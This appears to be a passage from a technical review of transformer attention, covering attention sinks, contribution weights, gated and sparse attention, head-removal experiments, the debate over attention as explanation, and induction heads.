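The effect on entropy follows from a simple formula. Let p be the weight on the first token, and let H′ be the entropy of the other weights after we rescale them to sum to 1. Then

H(a_i) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) H′

The last term shrinks as p grows, however widely the head spreads the rest of its weight. If H′ is 2.61 (13.6 tokens), raising p from 0.71 to 0.95 lowers the entropy of the whole row from 1.36 (3.9 tokens) to 0.33 (1.4 tokens). The head then looks like a near-perfect selector, although its distribution over the other tokens hasn't changed.

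These values are realistic. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Cirone measured an average first-token weight of 0.71 and an average entropy of 1.21, which rose to 2.61 when the first token was excluded. Most of the apparent sharpness of this model's attention therefore comes from the sink.

A sink also pushes the attention matrix towards rank 1, because rows that attend only to the first token are identical. Suppose a head attends only to the first token at 90 of 100 positions and selects a different token at each of the other ten. The singular values of its attention matrix are √90 (about 9.5) and ten 1s. The stable rank is 1.1, which reflects almost nothing but the sink, while the spectral effective rank is 6.5. If the head attends to the first token at 85% of positions and selects a different token at each of the other 15%, the stable rank is 1.18, which is the median for GPT-2's heads.

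The outputs can have a much higher rank than this. If the ten selected value vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, and the sink's value vector is perpendicular to them with length 0.1, the output matrix has singular values of 0.95 and ten 1s, so its stable rank is 10.9. The rule that outputs have the same effective rank as the attention matrix assumes that the value vectors have equal length, which isn't true when there is a sink.

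### Contribution weights

Measuring how much a sink adds requires taking the value vectors into account. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) proposes a norm-based analysis that uses the length of the weighted value vector, so a large weight on a tiny value vector gets a low score. But this analysis ignores direction, so it misses cases where two long vectors cancel.

Cunningham and Cirone's contribution weight, a_ij · (‖v_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) · cos(o_i, v_j), also accounts for the value vector's direction. It measures token j's share of the output's length along the output's direction. If a head gives 0.8 of its weight to a sink with value −1 and 0.2 to a word with value 10, both along the same axis, the output is −0.8 + 2 = 1.2. The sink's contribution is −0.8/1.2 ≈ −0.67, and the word's is 2/1.2 ≈ 1.67. The sink has four times the word's attention weight, but it only cancels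 part of the word's contribution.

Cunningham and Cirone define two versions. In one, o_i is the output of a single head. In the other, it is the sum of the outputs of all heads in the layer, so the contributions sum to 1 over all heads and tokens together. The second version can also show that a whole head adds little. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received 71% of the attention but made only 14% of the contribution by this version. (The paper lists exactly the same pair of figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, so one row may be a copying error.)

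They then tested how well each part of the formula predicts the contribution in Llama-3.1-8B. For web text, the table gives R², the share of the variation in contribution that a linear fit explains.

| Predictor | All tokens | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Weight × relative length | 0.489 | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Weight × cosine | 0.305 | 0.611 | 0.834 |
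| Relative length × cosine | 0.020 | 0.725 | 0.021 |

Over all tokens, attention weights explain 5.5% of the variation in contributions. Leaving out the first token raises this to 45%, because that token is a sink with large weights and small contributions, and one straight line can't fit both it and the ordinary relationship for other tokens. Most of the remaining variation depends on direction. Results on mathematics problems were almost the same.

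Using contribution weights also changes how concentrated heads appear. Cunningham and Cirone took the absolute values of the contributions, rescaled them to sum to 1, and computed the entropy. Each number in brackets is the exponential of the corresponding average entropy.

| Llama-3.1-8B | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1.21 (3.4) | 2.61 (13.6) |
| Weight × value length | 2.30 (10.0) | 2.58 (13.2) |
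| Contributions | 1.79 (6.0) | 2.27 (9.7) |

Across all tokens, contributions are more spread out than attention weights, because the sink's share of the contributions is much smaller than its share of the weights. Heads are therefore less selective than their raw weights suggest. Among the remaining tokens, contributions are more concentrated than the weights, so heads are more selective there than the weights suggest.

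In the removal tests, Cunningham and Cirone checked whether tokens with high contributions matter to the model. For each head, they scored every token by its average contribution to all later positions. They then set the values of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens to zero, layer by layer, and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. If the score is good, predictions should worsen a lot when the highest-scoring tokens are zeroed and little when the lowest-scoring ones are. They compared the layer version of the absolute contribution with raw attention weights and two measures that include value length but not direction.

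Contributions gave the best results at every removal rate in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, and raw weights gave the worst. Adding direction produced the largest single improvement. In Llama-3.1-8B, scoring tokens by contribution and removing the low-scoring ones also preserved accuracy on question-answering and other language tasks for longer.

These tests protected the sinks from removal. Without that protection, removing the tokens with the highest attention weights immediately ruined the models' predictions, since many of those tokens were sinks. Ranking tokens by contribution places sinks lower, so removing the top-ranked tokens did damage more gradually. But in Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, removing the lowest-scoring tokens caused early damage, because most of the measures ranked some of the sinks as unimportant. A model may therefore still need a token that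 contributes little to a head's output.

### What sinks do for the model

The simplest account is that a sink absorbs spare attention and otherwise does nothing. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this account. In five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, the sink's value vector was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than other value vectors in the same head. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that setting the first token's value vector to zero in all heads made performance only negligibly worse.

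Setting the token's value to zero leaves the attention weights unchanged, so the sink still receives the spare weight. If the token is deleted, softmax redistributes its weight to the other tokens. This explains how a model can tolerate a zero value but still fail when the start marker is missing, as the 120-million-parameter model did.

Barbero and colleagues argue that a deep model benefits from heads that do nothing because each layer of attention mixes information between positions, and too much mixing leads towards rank collapse. They bound how much changing one token can affect another by summing the products of attention weights along all paths between the two through the layers. Weight on a sink is taken away from the paths between other tokens, which lowers this bound. When they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the effect spread much further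 through the model without the start marker.

This account predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. The Llama 3.1 sink rates fit the first prediction. Barbero and colleagues tested the second by training small models on the same total number of tokens but with different text lengths. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token texts and much more common in those trained on longer texts.

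Neither trend rules out simple absorption, since a larger model may have more specialised heads whose function doesn't apply to a given text. The Gemma test also removes a token the model may have learned to depend on, so some of the extra spreading could occur because the model no longer works properly. The two accounts are compatible, because a sink can slow mixing just by absorbing weight.

Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks are not passive. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sink's value vector had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 with other value vectors, while those had a similarity of about 0.2 with each other. Mudarisov and colleagues also found that sink values point slightly away from the others in all five of their models. Because the values of ordinary tokens are slightly aligned, many small weights on them would add up to an unwanted contribution in a shared direction, and the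 sink could cancel part of it.

We can estimate the size of this effect. Suppose ordinary values have length 1 and a similarity of 0.2 with each other, so an even average over many of them has length 0.45. Give the sink's value a length of 0.2 and a similarity of −0.2 with each of them. If the head gives the sink weight p and spreads the rest evenly, its output has length

√(0.04p² − 0.08p(1 − p) + 0.2(1 − p)²)

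The length falls from 0.45 at p = 0 to 0.14 at p = 0.75, then rises to 0.20 at p = 1. The head therefore adds least when it gives the sink about three quarters of its weight, rather than all of it. Cunningham and Cirone found the same kind of minimum in real heads, at sink weights well below 1.

To test whether the cancellation matters, they shrank the sink's value in layers 2 to 30. The model's predictions became steadily worse, which they take as evidence that sinks actively suppress information. The other value-zeroing experiment did almost no damage, but that contradicts this result only if the steady decline here was large. A sink's value is also much like a constant that the head adds wherever it attends to the sink, and later layers may have learned to expect that constant. Shrinking it could then hurt predictions even if its direction cancelled nothing.

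Their other evidence has a similar limitation. When they set the sink's value to zero, short head outputs moved into the range of directions that ordinary values occupy. This is expected, because without the sink an output is a weighted average of ordinary values. The geometry shows that sinks oppose ordinary values, but not yet how much this helps the model.

Sinks may also differ in function. Fesser and colleagues distinguish a sink that lets a head do nothing from a "broadcast" sink, whose value has a normal norm and which adds nearly the same vector at every position. Both kinds can have the same attention pattern. If a head gives a sink at least 1 − ε of its weight, its output has norm at most δ, and all its values have norm at most V, then the sink's value has norm at most (δ + εV)/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and V = 1, this limit is about 0.16. A broadcast sink's value exceeds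 such a limit, and its outputs have a stable rank close to 1.

They found both kinds in DINOv2, a vision transformer. Setting a do-nothing sink's value to zero hardly changed the final image representation, while giving it an ordinary value disrupted the representation. Setting a broadcast sink's value to zero had a substantial effect. Replacing it with the sink value from a different image changed the representation much less than replacing it with an ordinary value, which suggests that these heads broadcast mostly the same information for every image. A broadcast head attends to one token and affects the model without extracting a specific feature of the input.

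### Gates, sink terms and sparse attention

Some newer models give heads another way to do nothing. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies each entry of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current position's vector:

gated output = sigmoid(W_gate x_i) ⊙ Σ_j a_ij W_V x_j

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the output matrix W_O acts afterwards. A head can now close its gate instead of attending to a sink. In the 15-billion-parameter model, training with this gate cut the average first-token weight from 46.7% to 4.8%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the gate adds fewer than 2 million parameters. The gate changes the attention weights only indirectly, because during training the head no longer needs a place to put spare weight.

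*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports experiments in which sinks disappeared only if the gate depended on the current vector and each head had its own gate. A fixed gate left the sinks in place, and a single gate shared by all heads at a position removed them only partly. This is consistent with heads being active and dormant at different times.

A learned sink term takes a different approach. It adds a number b, which the model learns for each head, to the softmax:

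a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b) + Σ_l exp(s_il))

OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash both do this, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). The extra term takes a share of the weight but has no value vector, so the weights on real tokens sum to less than 1. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that these weights equal the ordinary softmax weights multiplied by a gate, sigmoid(log Σ_l exp(s_il) − b). The gate closes when all the scores are low compared with b. Unlike the gate above, it depends only on the scores.

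Learned sink terms remove fewer first-token sinks than output gates do. *Softpick* (2025) compares several designs, including one that adds a fixed 1 to the softmax denominator.

| Attention | Sink rate, threshold 0.2 | Sink rate, threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 48.0% | 34.9% |
| Softmax with 1 added | 24.4% | 16.4% |
| Learned sink term | 19.3% | 8.8% |
| Output gate | 5.0% | 2.0% |

GPT-OSS 20B still has first-token sinks, particularly in its middle layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that they remain because the learned term has no value vector, so a head that adds a constant must still get it from the first token.

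Built-in sparse attention, in which a selector picks a limited set of tokens for each position, doesn't remove sinks either. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that many heads still gave the first token substantial weight, even when the selector wasn't forced to include it. A learned sink term absorbed this weight in some heads but not others, and the final design omits it.

Removing one kind of sink can also produce more of another. When Fesser and colleagues added output gates to a vision transformer, do-nothing sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Adding a separate pathway for information shared by all positions reduced broadcast sinks to 0.53. It isn't clear whether the same happens in language models.

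### How gating changes the rank of outputs

Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, analysed the effect of gates on rank. They start from the matrix Y of head outputs before the output matrix, with one row per position. If the values have no preferred direction, the expected value of YYᵀ is proportional to

AAᵀ = Σ_j A_j A_jᵀ

where A_j is column j of the attention matrix, which lists how much weight each position gives to token j. A sink has a column full of large entries, so its term dominates the sum and creates one strong direction in the outputs. Kim and colleagues prove that a gate can only reduce the strength of such a direction or leave it unchanged. The reduction is greatest if the gate is nearly closed at the positions that attend to the sink.

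They tested this in a gated 1-billion-parameter Qwen model by comparing each layer's output just before and after the gate. The effective rank, computed here from squared singular values after standardising each feature, was higher after the gate. The strongest direction was also much less aligned with the sink columns.

The gate's effect was moderately selective. It removed about 95% of the raw energy both from directions closely aligned with the sink and from other directions. A difference appeared only after standardisation, when the closely aligned directions kept 74% of their strength and the others kept 94.5%. When Kim and colleagues replaced each gate with its average over features, these figures rose to 96% and 99%, so the difference depends mostly on the gate treating features differently.

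They also trained the Pythia-410M architecture with and without gates. The average first-token weight was 0.084 without gates and 0.013 with them. Even the ungated model's average was low, because its sink formed mainly in the middle and later layers.

### Comparing entropies across designs

In a gated model, the attention weights still sum to 1, so we can still compute their entropy. But an idle head no longer has to attend to the first token. If its gate is closed, it can spread its weights over the whole text without affecting the output. An idle head can therefore have low entropy in a model without gates and high entropy in a gated one.

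With a learned sink term, the entropy depends on whether we count the term as a token. Suppose the term gets 0.9 of the attention weight and four real tokens get 0.025 each. The effective token count is 1.6 if we include the term, but 4 if we leave it out and rescale the other weights.

Sparse attention lowers the maximum entropy of a row. A row that can use only 2,000 of 100,000 tokens has an entropy of at most log 2,000, or 7.6, compared with 11.5 for full attention. If we normalise by the full-attention maximum, a row that spreads its weight evenly over those 2,000 tokens scores 0.66 instead of 1.

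Contribution weights avoid some of these problems because we can apply the gate to each value before computing its share of the output. The result still depends on whether we use the head's output or the whole layer's. If a gate shrinks all of a head's output equally, each token's share of that head's output stays the same, so a nearly closed head can look as selective as an open one. The head's share of the layer's output does shrink with the gate.

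## Tests that remove, replace or alter attention

If sharp heads retrieve specific information and broad heads only summarise the context, changing the attention of each kind should affect a model differently. Researchers test this by setting a head's output to zero, replacing its attention weights with a fixed pattern such as an even average, or altering those weights on a single text.

The tests can give different results because each one leaves something different in place. In the earlier example, a sink has a value of length 0.2 and ordinary values have length 1. Removing a head that puts all its weight on the sink changes the output by 0.20. Replacing its weights with an even average over a long text changes the output by 0.57, because the head now adds something to the output where it used to add almost nothing. For a head that already averages evenly, removal changes the output by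 0.45 and an even average changes nothing, so a broad head's output can matter even when its exact attention weights don't.

### Confidence and pruning in a translation model

The best-known evidence that sharp heads matter comes from *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019). They studied a translation model's encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, which had six layers of eight heads. They defined a head's confidence as the largest weight in each token's row of attention weights, leaving out the end-of-sentence marker, averaged over many tokens. They measured a head's importance by tracing the score of the model's top-ranked output word back through the network to that head.

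The heads' importance agreed with their confidence "to a reasonable extent". Many of the most important heads were positional: their largest weight fell on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. Every positional head had a confidence above 0.8.

The clear exception was the most important head in the first layer, which had low confidence. In a model trained on film subtitles, this head gave its largest weight to the rarest word in 66% of the sentences that contained a fairly uncommon word, and to one of the two rarest in 83%. A head can do this without being sharp. For example, if it gives 0.20 to the rarest of 24 tokens and about 0.035 to each of the others, its largest weight is always on the rarest token, but its effective token count is 20.

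To see which heads the model needed, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a learned gate and continued training with a penalty on open gates. Almost every gate ended up fully open or fully closed. They kept the decoder, which writes the translation, fixed so that it couldn't compensate for the removed heads. On a standard translation data set, a model with 10 of the 48 encoder heads scored within 0.15 points of the full model in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. On subtitles, a model with 4 heads scored within 0.25 points.

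A model trained on subtitles and pruned to 17 heads still had heads for every identified function, including attention to rare words. The pruning therefore favoured heads with recognisable functions rather than sharp heads in general. As pruning removed heads, some of the remaining positional heads also began to track grammatical relations, so the result doesn't show what each removed head contributed to the original model.

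Heads that a trained model can do without may still help it learn. When Voita and colleagues pruned the encoder and decoder together, from 144 heads to 26, the score fell from 29.6 to 28.9. A model trained from scratch with the same 26 heads reached only 28.4.

Later work supports the finding that models can lose many heads with little drop in performance, but gives less support to the link between a head's importance and its confidence.

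### Removing heads by entropy

Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, tested entropy directly as a way to choose which heads to remove. They used BERT models trained for eight language tasks and compared several orders of removal. One order removed the heads with the lowest attention entropy first. Another used a gradient-based importance score, which estimates how much the prediction error would change if a head's output shrank slightly. Their own method combined the two:

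score = α × importance + (1 − α) × (1 − entropy)

The method rescales both measures to between 0 and 1 and removes the heads with the lowest scores first. If two heads are equally important, it removes the one with broader attention first. With no heads removed, the average over the eight tasks was 86.8.

| Heads removed | Random order | Sharpest first | Least important first | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
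| 10% | 85.7 | 86.0 | 86.4 | 86.5 |
| 30% | 79.6 | 73.6 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| 50% | 69.8 | 66.4 | 79.5 | 81.4 |

Removing the sharpest 30% or 50% of heads did more damage on average than removing the same number at random, which supports the idea that sharp heads matter. But the effect varied by task. At 50%, removing the sharpest heads did less damage than random removal on five of the eight tasks and much more on the other three.

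Pruning heads by importance worked far better than pruning them by entropy. Adding entropy to importance gained 0.1, 0.7 and 1.9 points, and some of this gain could come from tuning α separately for each task and level of pruning. None of these orders removed the broadest heads first, so the comparison doesn't show how much the model's performance depended on them.

Chen and colleagues ran that test on Qwen3-0.6B, which has 448 heads. They removed four broad heads, whose normalised entropy stayed above 0.5 on all 11 tasks in their survey. In a separate run, they removed three sharp heads, whose entropy stayed below 0.06. They also removed four random sets of three or four heads.

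| Task | Full model | Without 4 broad heads | Without 3 sharp heads | Without random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 27.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 to 25.0 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 32.0 | 7.0 | 29.0 | 27.0 to 37.0 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 50.5 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 45.5 to 50.5 |
| NarrativeQA (questions on stories) | 13.7 | 11.0 | 14.2 | 12.2 to 14.5 |
| Finding a fact in a long text | 81.0 | 69.0 | 80.0 | 72.0 to 84.0 |

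Removing a set of broad heads, less than 1% of the total, lowered the model's mathematics score by about 80%, while removing the sharp heads did no more damage than removing random ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that broad heads are critical for reasoning. But the model also scored only 18% on MMLU, where guessing among four options would give 25%. It was probably often failing to give a usable answer, which suggests a more general breakdown.

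The experiment also can't separate the effect of the heads' broad attention from the effect of their position. Three of the four broad heads are in the first layer, where a change affects everything that follows, and the fourth is in the second. The random sets together contain only one first-layer head. One random set also includes the broad head from the second layer, and with that set removed the model still scored 24.0 and 32.0 in mathematics. The collapse therefore depends on the first-layer heads. A better control would remove sharper heads from the first layer.

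In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) kept only the sharpest attention heads in RecurrentGemma and Jamba, hybrid models in which most layers carry information forward in a running state and only a minority use attention. They ranked the heads by entropy as the model ran and set all but the k lowest-entropy heads in each layer to zero. The ranking can change from one token to the next, so this method suits heads that select on some inputs and average on others.

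The main task was to find one sentence, the "needle", in a long collection of essays. Jamba has 32 heads per attention layer, and it still found the needle almost every time when only the five sharpest were kept, but always failed when all were removed. The paper places the collapse at four heads in one passage and at six in another. On MMLU, the score fell by about 6 points with five heads kept and by about 42 with none. On GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks, keeping the five sharpest heads gave slightly worse results than keeping none.

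These results show that a few heads are enough for retrieval, but not that those heads have to be sharp. Michalak and Abreu report no run that keeps five random heads or the five broadest.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trains models on abstract data before their main task, then tests whether low-entropy or high-entropy attention heads account for the benefit. Transferring only the three lowest-entropy heads worked as well as transferring all the attention heads, and sometimes better. Transferring the three highest-entropy heads gave about the same accuracy as no pretraining on abstract data. The results cover ten random seeds, but the paper identified the low-entropy heads after training on the main task, so some of them may have become low-entropy because they were useful for that task.

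The benefit in this experiment came from the sharp heads, whereas removing the sharp heads from Qwen3-0.6B did little harm. Attention sinks may explain much of the difference, since Qwen's sharp heads mostly attend to sinks or nearby tokens, and removing an idle head has little effect. Voita and colleagues excluded the end-of-sentence marker, a likely sink, from their confidence measure, which may be why confidence tracked importance as well as it did.

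Choosing heads by their outputs avoids this problem. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) collected each head's outputs over many prompts in Mistral-7B and approximated them using only the directions that the model uses to predict certain words, such as country names. They ranked a head higher for a concept when these directions explained more of the variation in its outputs.

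Reversing the sign of the top eight heads, 0.8% of the total, noticeably reduced accuracy on questions whose answer was a country, and less so on other questions. Reversing ten random sets of heads from the same layers had no significant effect. On two sets of prompts designed to provoke offensive text, reversing 32 heads cut toxic responses to 66% and 49% of their original number, while reversing random heads left them at 113% and 95%. Basile and colleagues didn't compare their ranking with entropy, but their controls rule out the layer effect that complicates the Qwen result.

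The result of a removal test can also depend on the stage of training. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), removing one head from a 14-million-parameter model impaired its ability to tell word senses apart early in training, and removing another head from the same layer impaired it later. In a 410-million-parameter model, removing the studied heads had a small effect averaged over layers, but none at the best-performing layer.

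### Replacing heads with a fixed average

Ramsauer and colleagues tested whether BERT's broad heads need to compute their attention weights. For each row of attention weights, they counted the smallest number of tokens, k, that together hold 90% of the weight. They sorted the heads by their median k relative to text length.

| Class | Median k | In a text of 512 tokens | Where common in BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
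| I | More than 1/2 of the tokens | Over 256 | First layer |
| II | 1/8 to 1/2 | 65 to 256 | Layers 3 to 5 |
| III | 1/32 to 1/8 | 17 to 64 | Layers 10 to 12 |
| IV | At most 1/32 | 16 or fewer | Layers 6 to 8 |

Class IV, the sharpest class, can include heads that average over as many as 16 tokens, so a head in this class doesn't necessarily select a single token.

They then made every head in one layer average evenly over the whole text, without retraining the model, and repeated this for each layer. In the first layer, this hardly affected BERT's predictions of hidden words. The damage was much greater in the last layers than in the first or middle ones.

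The most sensitive layers were those where heads typically spread 90% of their weight over a few dozen tokens, not the middle layers, which contain many sharp class IV heads. Sharpness therefore did not determine how much a layer needed its attention weights. Losing those weights may have mattered little for many of the sharp heads in the middle layers, since BERT's layers 6 to 10 give over half their attention to a marker token. The last layers' behavior is consistent with averaging over a selected group of tokens, where the choice of group matters even though no single token dominates.

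This comparison is between whole layers, so a layer's result could depend on a few heads outside its most common class. Like the Qwen experiment, it also doesn't separate the effect of sharpness from that of depth.

In a second test, Ramsauer and colleagues trained a small BERT model whose first layer, from the start, averaged over positions using weights that were the same for every text. The weights for each position followed a bell curve with a learned centre and width. For a head in the standard BERT model, this would take about 1,000 parameters instead of the 98,000 in its query and key matrices. The small model learned about as well as one with ordinary attention, so the first layer can work without choosing tokens by their content. However, a narrow bell curve could still pick out a neighbouring position.

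A head that averages evenly over the context still supplies the average of the value vectors, while removing the head takes that average away. This difference could explain why removing three first-layer heads ruined Qwen's mathematics, which seems to conflict with the BERT result. If Qwen's broad heads work like BERT's, their outputs could be essential even though their exact attention weights are not. Nobody has shown this for Qwen, but replacing those three heads with even averages would be a simple test.

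### The dispute over attention as explanation

In a separate line of work, researchers changed the attention weights on individual texts to test whether the weights explain a model's predictions. The first studies used recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a running state. In these studies, attention combined the states at all positions into one weighted average for a classifier.

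*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the prediction and the change in the prediction when the word is left out. Attention weights often correlated weakly with both measures, although the two measures correlated well with each other.

They also shuffled the attention weights. In many texts the prediction hardly changed, even when one word had held a large share of the attention. They then searched for a different set of weights for each text that would leave the prediction nearly unchanged, and found very different ones. They concluded that attention weights of this kind do not provide meaningful explanations.

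A large attention weight can make little difference when the words contribute similar amounts. Suppose a film review contains "brilliant" and "moving", whose states count 2.0 and 1.8 towards a positive verdict. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the total is 1.96, which a sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.88. Swapping the weights lowers the probability only to 0.86. If the second word counted 0, the same swap would lower it from 0.83 to 0.60. Shuffling therefore tests both whether the network uses the attended word and whether that word's contribution differs from the others'.

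Jain and Wallace report a case of the second kind, in which shuffling a model's attention weights greatly changed its positive predictions when it identified diabetes from medical notes. They suggest that a few words are very reliable signs of the disease, so the prediction drops when those words lose their weight.

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes a different test, in which Serrano and Smith (2019) set the highest attention weights of a trained model to zero. Redundancy complicates this test too, because an unchanged prediction can mean either that the erased word was unimportant or that another word could replace it. For example, if we erase the weight on "brilliant" and give it all to "moving", the probability is still 0.86.

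The main objection to the search for alternative weights is that the model never produces them. *Learning to Deceive* points out that there are endless sets of weights to choose from, so finding several that give the same prediction is unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), add that the search treated the weights as independent of the parameters that compute them and chose weights for each text separately, whereas a real model has to produce the weights for every text with one set of parameters.

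Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a second network to give the same predictions as the first with attention weights as different as possible. This only partly succeeded. The new weights were closer to the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found, according to the summary in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). They also carried less information. When Wiegreffe and Pinter used each set of weights to guide a simpler classifier that sees no context, the original weights gave better results. They concluded that attention isn't the only true explanation of a prediction, but that the earlier experiments hadn't ruled it out as an explanation.

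*Attention is not not Explanation* tests only recurrent networks, and only part of the dispute applies to transformers. In any attention head, moving weight between tokens with similar value vectors hardly changes the output. But we can infer little about how sensitive a transformer is to changes in attention from a classifier that receives a single weighted average, because in a transformer other heads may supply the same information, or a small change in an early layer may affect many later heads.

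In Cunningham and Cirone's removal tests on transformers, raw attention weights did worse than measures that include the value vectors. This supports the warning about raw weights, but not the claim that the weights are meaningless.

### Different weights, same output

*On Identifiability in Transformers* gives a mathematical reason why a head's output need not reveal its attention pattern. The argument takes a few steps.

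Stack the value vectors of n tokens as the rows of a matrix V, where each value has d_v entries. If a is a row of attention weights, the head's output is aV, leaving aside the output matrix. Now suppose that a vector z satisfies zV = 0. Then

(a + z)V = aV + zV = aV

so changing the weights from a to a + z leaves the output exactly the same. The rank of V is at most d_v, so there are at least n − d_v independent vectors of this kind. The new weights must still sum to 1, which means that the entries of z must sum to 0. This leaves at least n − d_v − 1. Softmax weights are always positive, and a small enough multiple of z keeps them positive.

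Each value vector in a BERT head has 64 entries, so in a text of 512 tokens there are at least 447 independent ways to change a row of attention weights without changing its output.

Three tokens are enough for an example if each value is a single number. Let the values be 0, 1 and 2.

| Weights | Effective token count | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 0.49, 0.02, 0.49 | 2.2 | 1 |
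| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.0 | 1 |

One row selects the middle token, one splits its weight between the outer two, and one averages over all three. Each row passes the same output, 1, to the rest of the model, so the output alone doesn't show whether the head was selecting or averaging.

Effective attention is the part of the weights that affects the output. In this example, it is the projection of each row onto the direction (0, 1, 2), which is (0, 0.2, 0.4) for all three rows. The third token gets twice as much effective attention as the second, even when the head gave the second token 98% of its weight. Effective attention is useful for comparing how different rows affect the output, but it isn't a corrected record of where the head attended.

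One limit of this argument is that attention weights cannot be negative. In the example, an output of 2 is possible only if the third token has all the weight, because any weight on the others would lower it. The same holds for longer vectors whenever the selected token's value isn't a weighted average of the other values. If values have 64 entries, similar lengths and random directions, nearly every token meets this condition at ordinary text lengths. It is then possible to tell which token a perfectly sharp head selected from its output, although many attention patterns could usually produce the output of a broad head. A sink with a very short value may be an exception, because a head could also produce a near-zero output by averaging over values that cancel.

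The objection about weights that the model never produces also applies here. For a given text, a head can vary its weights only through its query. Suppose the queries and keys in the example are also single numbers, and the keys are 0, 1 and 2. Then only a query of 0 gives an output of 1, so the even row is the only available row with that output. If the keys are instead 0, 1 and 0, every query gives an output of 1, and the head can move from an even average to near-perfect selection without changing the output. Whether the head can produce the alternative weights therefore depends on its keys, which the argument leaves out.

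The freedom to change the weights without changing the output is also specific to one set of values, so a change that leaves the output unchanged on one text will usually alter it on another. Researchers don't have to infer the weights from the output, because the model computes the weights first and anyone can record them. The argument casts doubt on using the recorded weights to infer what the head passes on.

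### Flattening attention during retrieval

Few experiments sharpen or flatten attention in current language models without changing anything else. Michalak and Abreu ran one on RecurrentGemma-2B, changing the attention weights while the model was writing its answer. The needle, the sentence the model had to retrieve, recommended a sandwich and a sunny day in San Francisco's Dolores Park.

| Attention weights while answering | Retrieval score |
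|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.3% |
| Zero on the needle, unchanged elsewhere | 3.7% |
| Unchanged on the needle, zero elsewhere | 85.7% |
| Equal on all needle tokens, zero elsewhere | 3.7% |

In the last two rows of the table, the model could attend only to the needle. With the original weights it did better than the unmodified model, but with equal weights it did no better than when it couldn't attend to the needle at all. Its answers still made sense but were off topic.

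When the model began its answer, the attention weights had a large peak on the word it had to produce next. Michalak and Abreu suspect that this peak moves along the sentence as the model writes, though they didn't check. If they are right, the model has to select a different word at each step, and an even average over the sentence doesn't indicate which word comes next. In BERT's first layer, by contrast, an even average worked almost as well as the real weights.

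The experiment equalised the weights in every attention head at once, so it doesn't show which heads need to be sharp. Michalak and Abreu also call equalising the weights a crude intervention that they hadn't investigated thoroughly. A more precise test would equalise the weights in one head at a time and compare it with other heads in the same layer.

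## Close studies of single heads

Researchers study heads one at a time to learn what each one computes. They check where a head attends on many texts, which features produce its scores and what it writes to the residual stream. Removing a head or flattening its attention shows only how much the model depends on it.

### Induction heads

The usual reading of sharp attention works best for induction heads, which in "the cat sat and the" attend from the last "the" to "cat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain this with two heads in different layers:

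1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from "cat" to the first "the". It adds information to the vector at "cat" that the preceding token was "the".
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "the", with this information at every earlier position. The two match at "cat", so "cat" gets nearly all the weight.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "cat", which raises the probability of "cat" as the next token.

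Let W_prev be the W_OV matrix of the previous-token head. This head adds W_prev x_{j−1} to the vector at position j, so the induction head's score contains the term

x_iᵀ W_QK W_prev x_{j−1} / √d_k

The term is large when positions i and j − 1 hold the same token. The term depends on the output of an earlier head, so induction heads occur in models with two attention layers but not in models with one.

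The rule works for any pair of tokens, whether or not they appeared together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised word statistics do not help. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence, and its output must make that token more likely.

All three claims in the usual reading hold for such a head. It attends to one token, it passes on that token's identity, and a describable feature explains why it attended there. But even here, the feature that produced the attention differs from the one the head copies, because the head attends to "cat" based on the word before it and then copies the identity of "cat" itself.

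*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that setting the output of all induction heads to zero reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance without these heads but did much worse than with them intact. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

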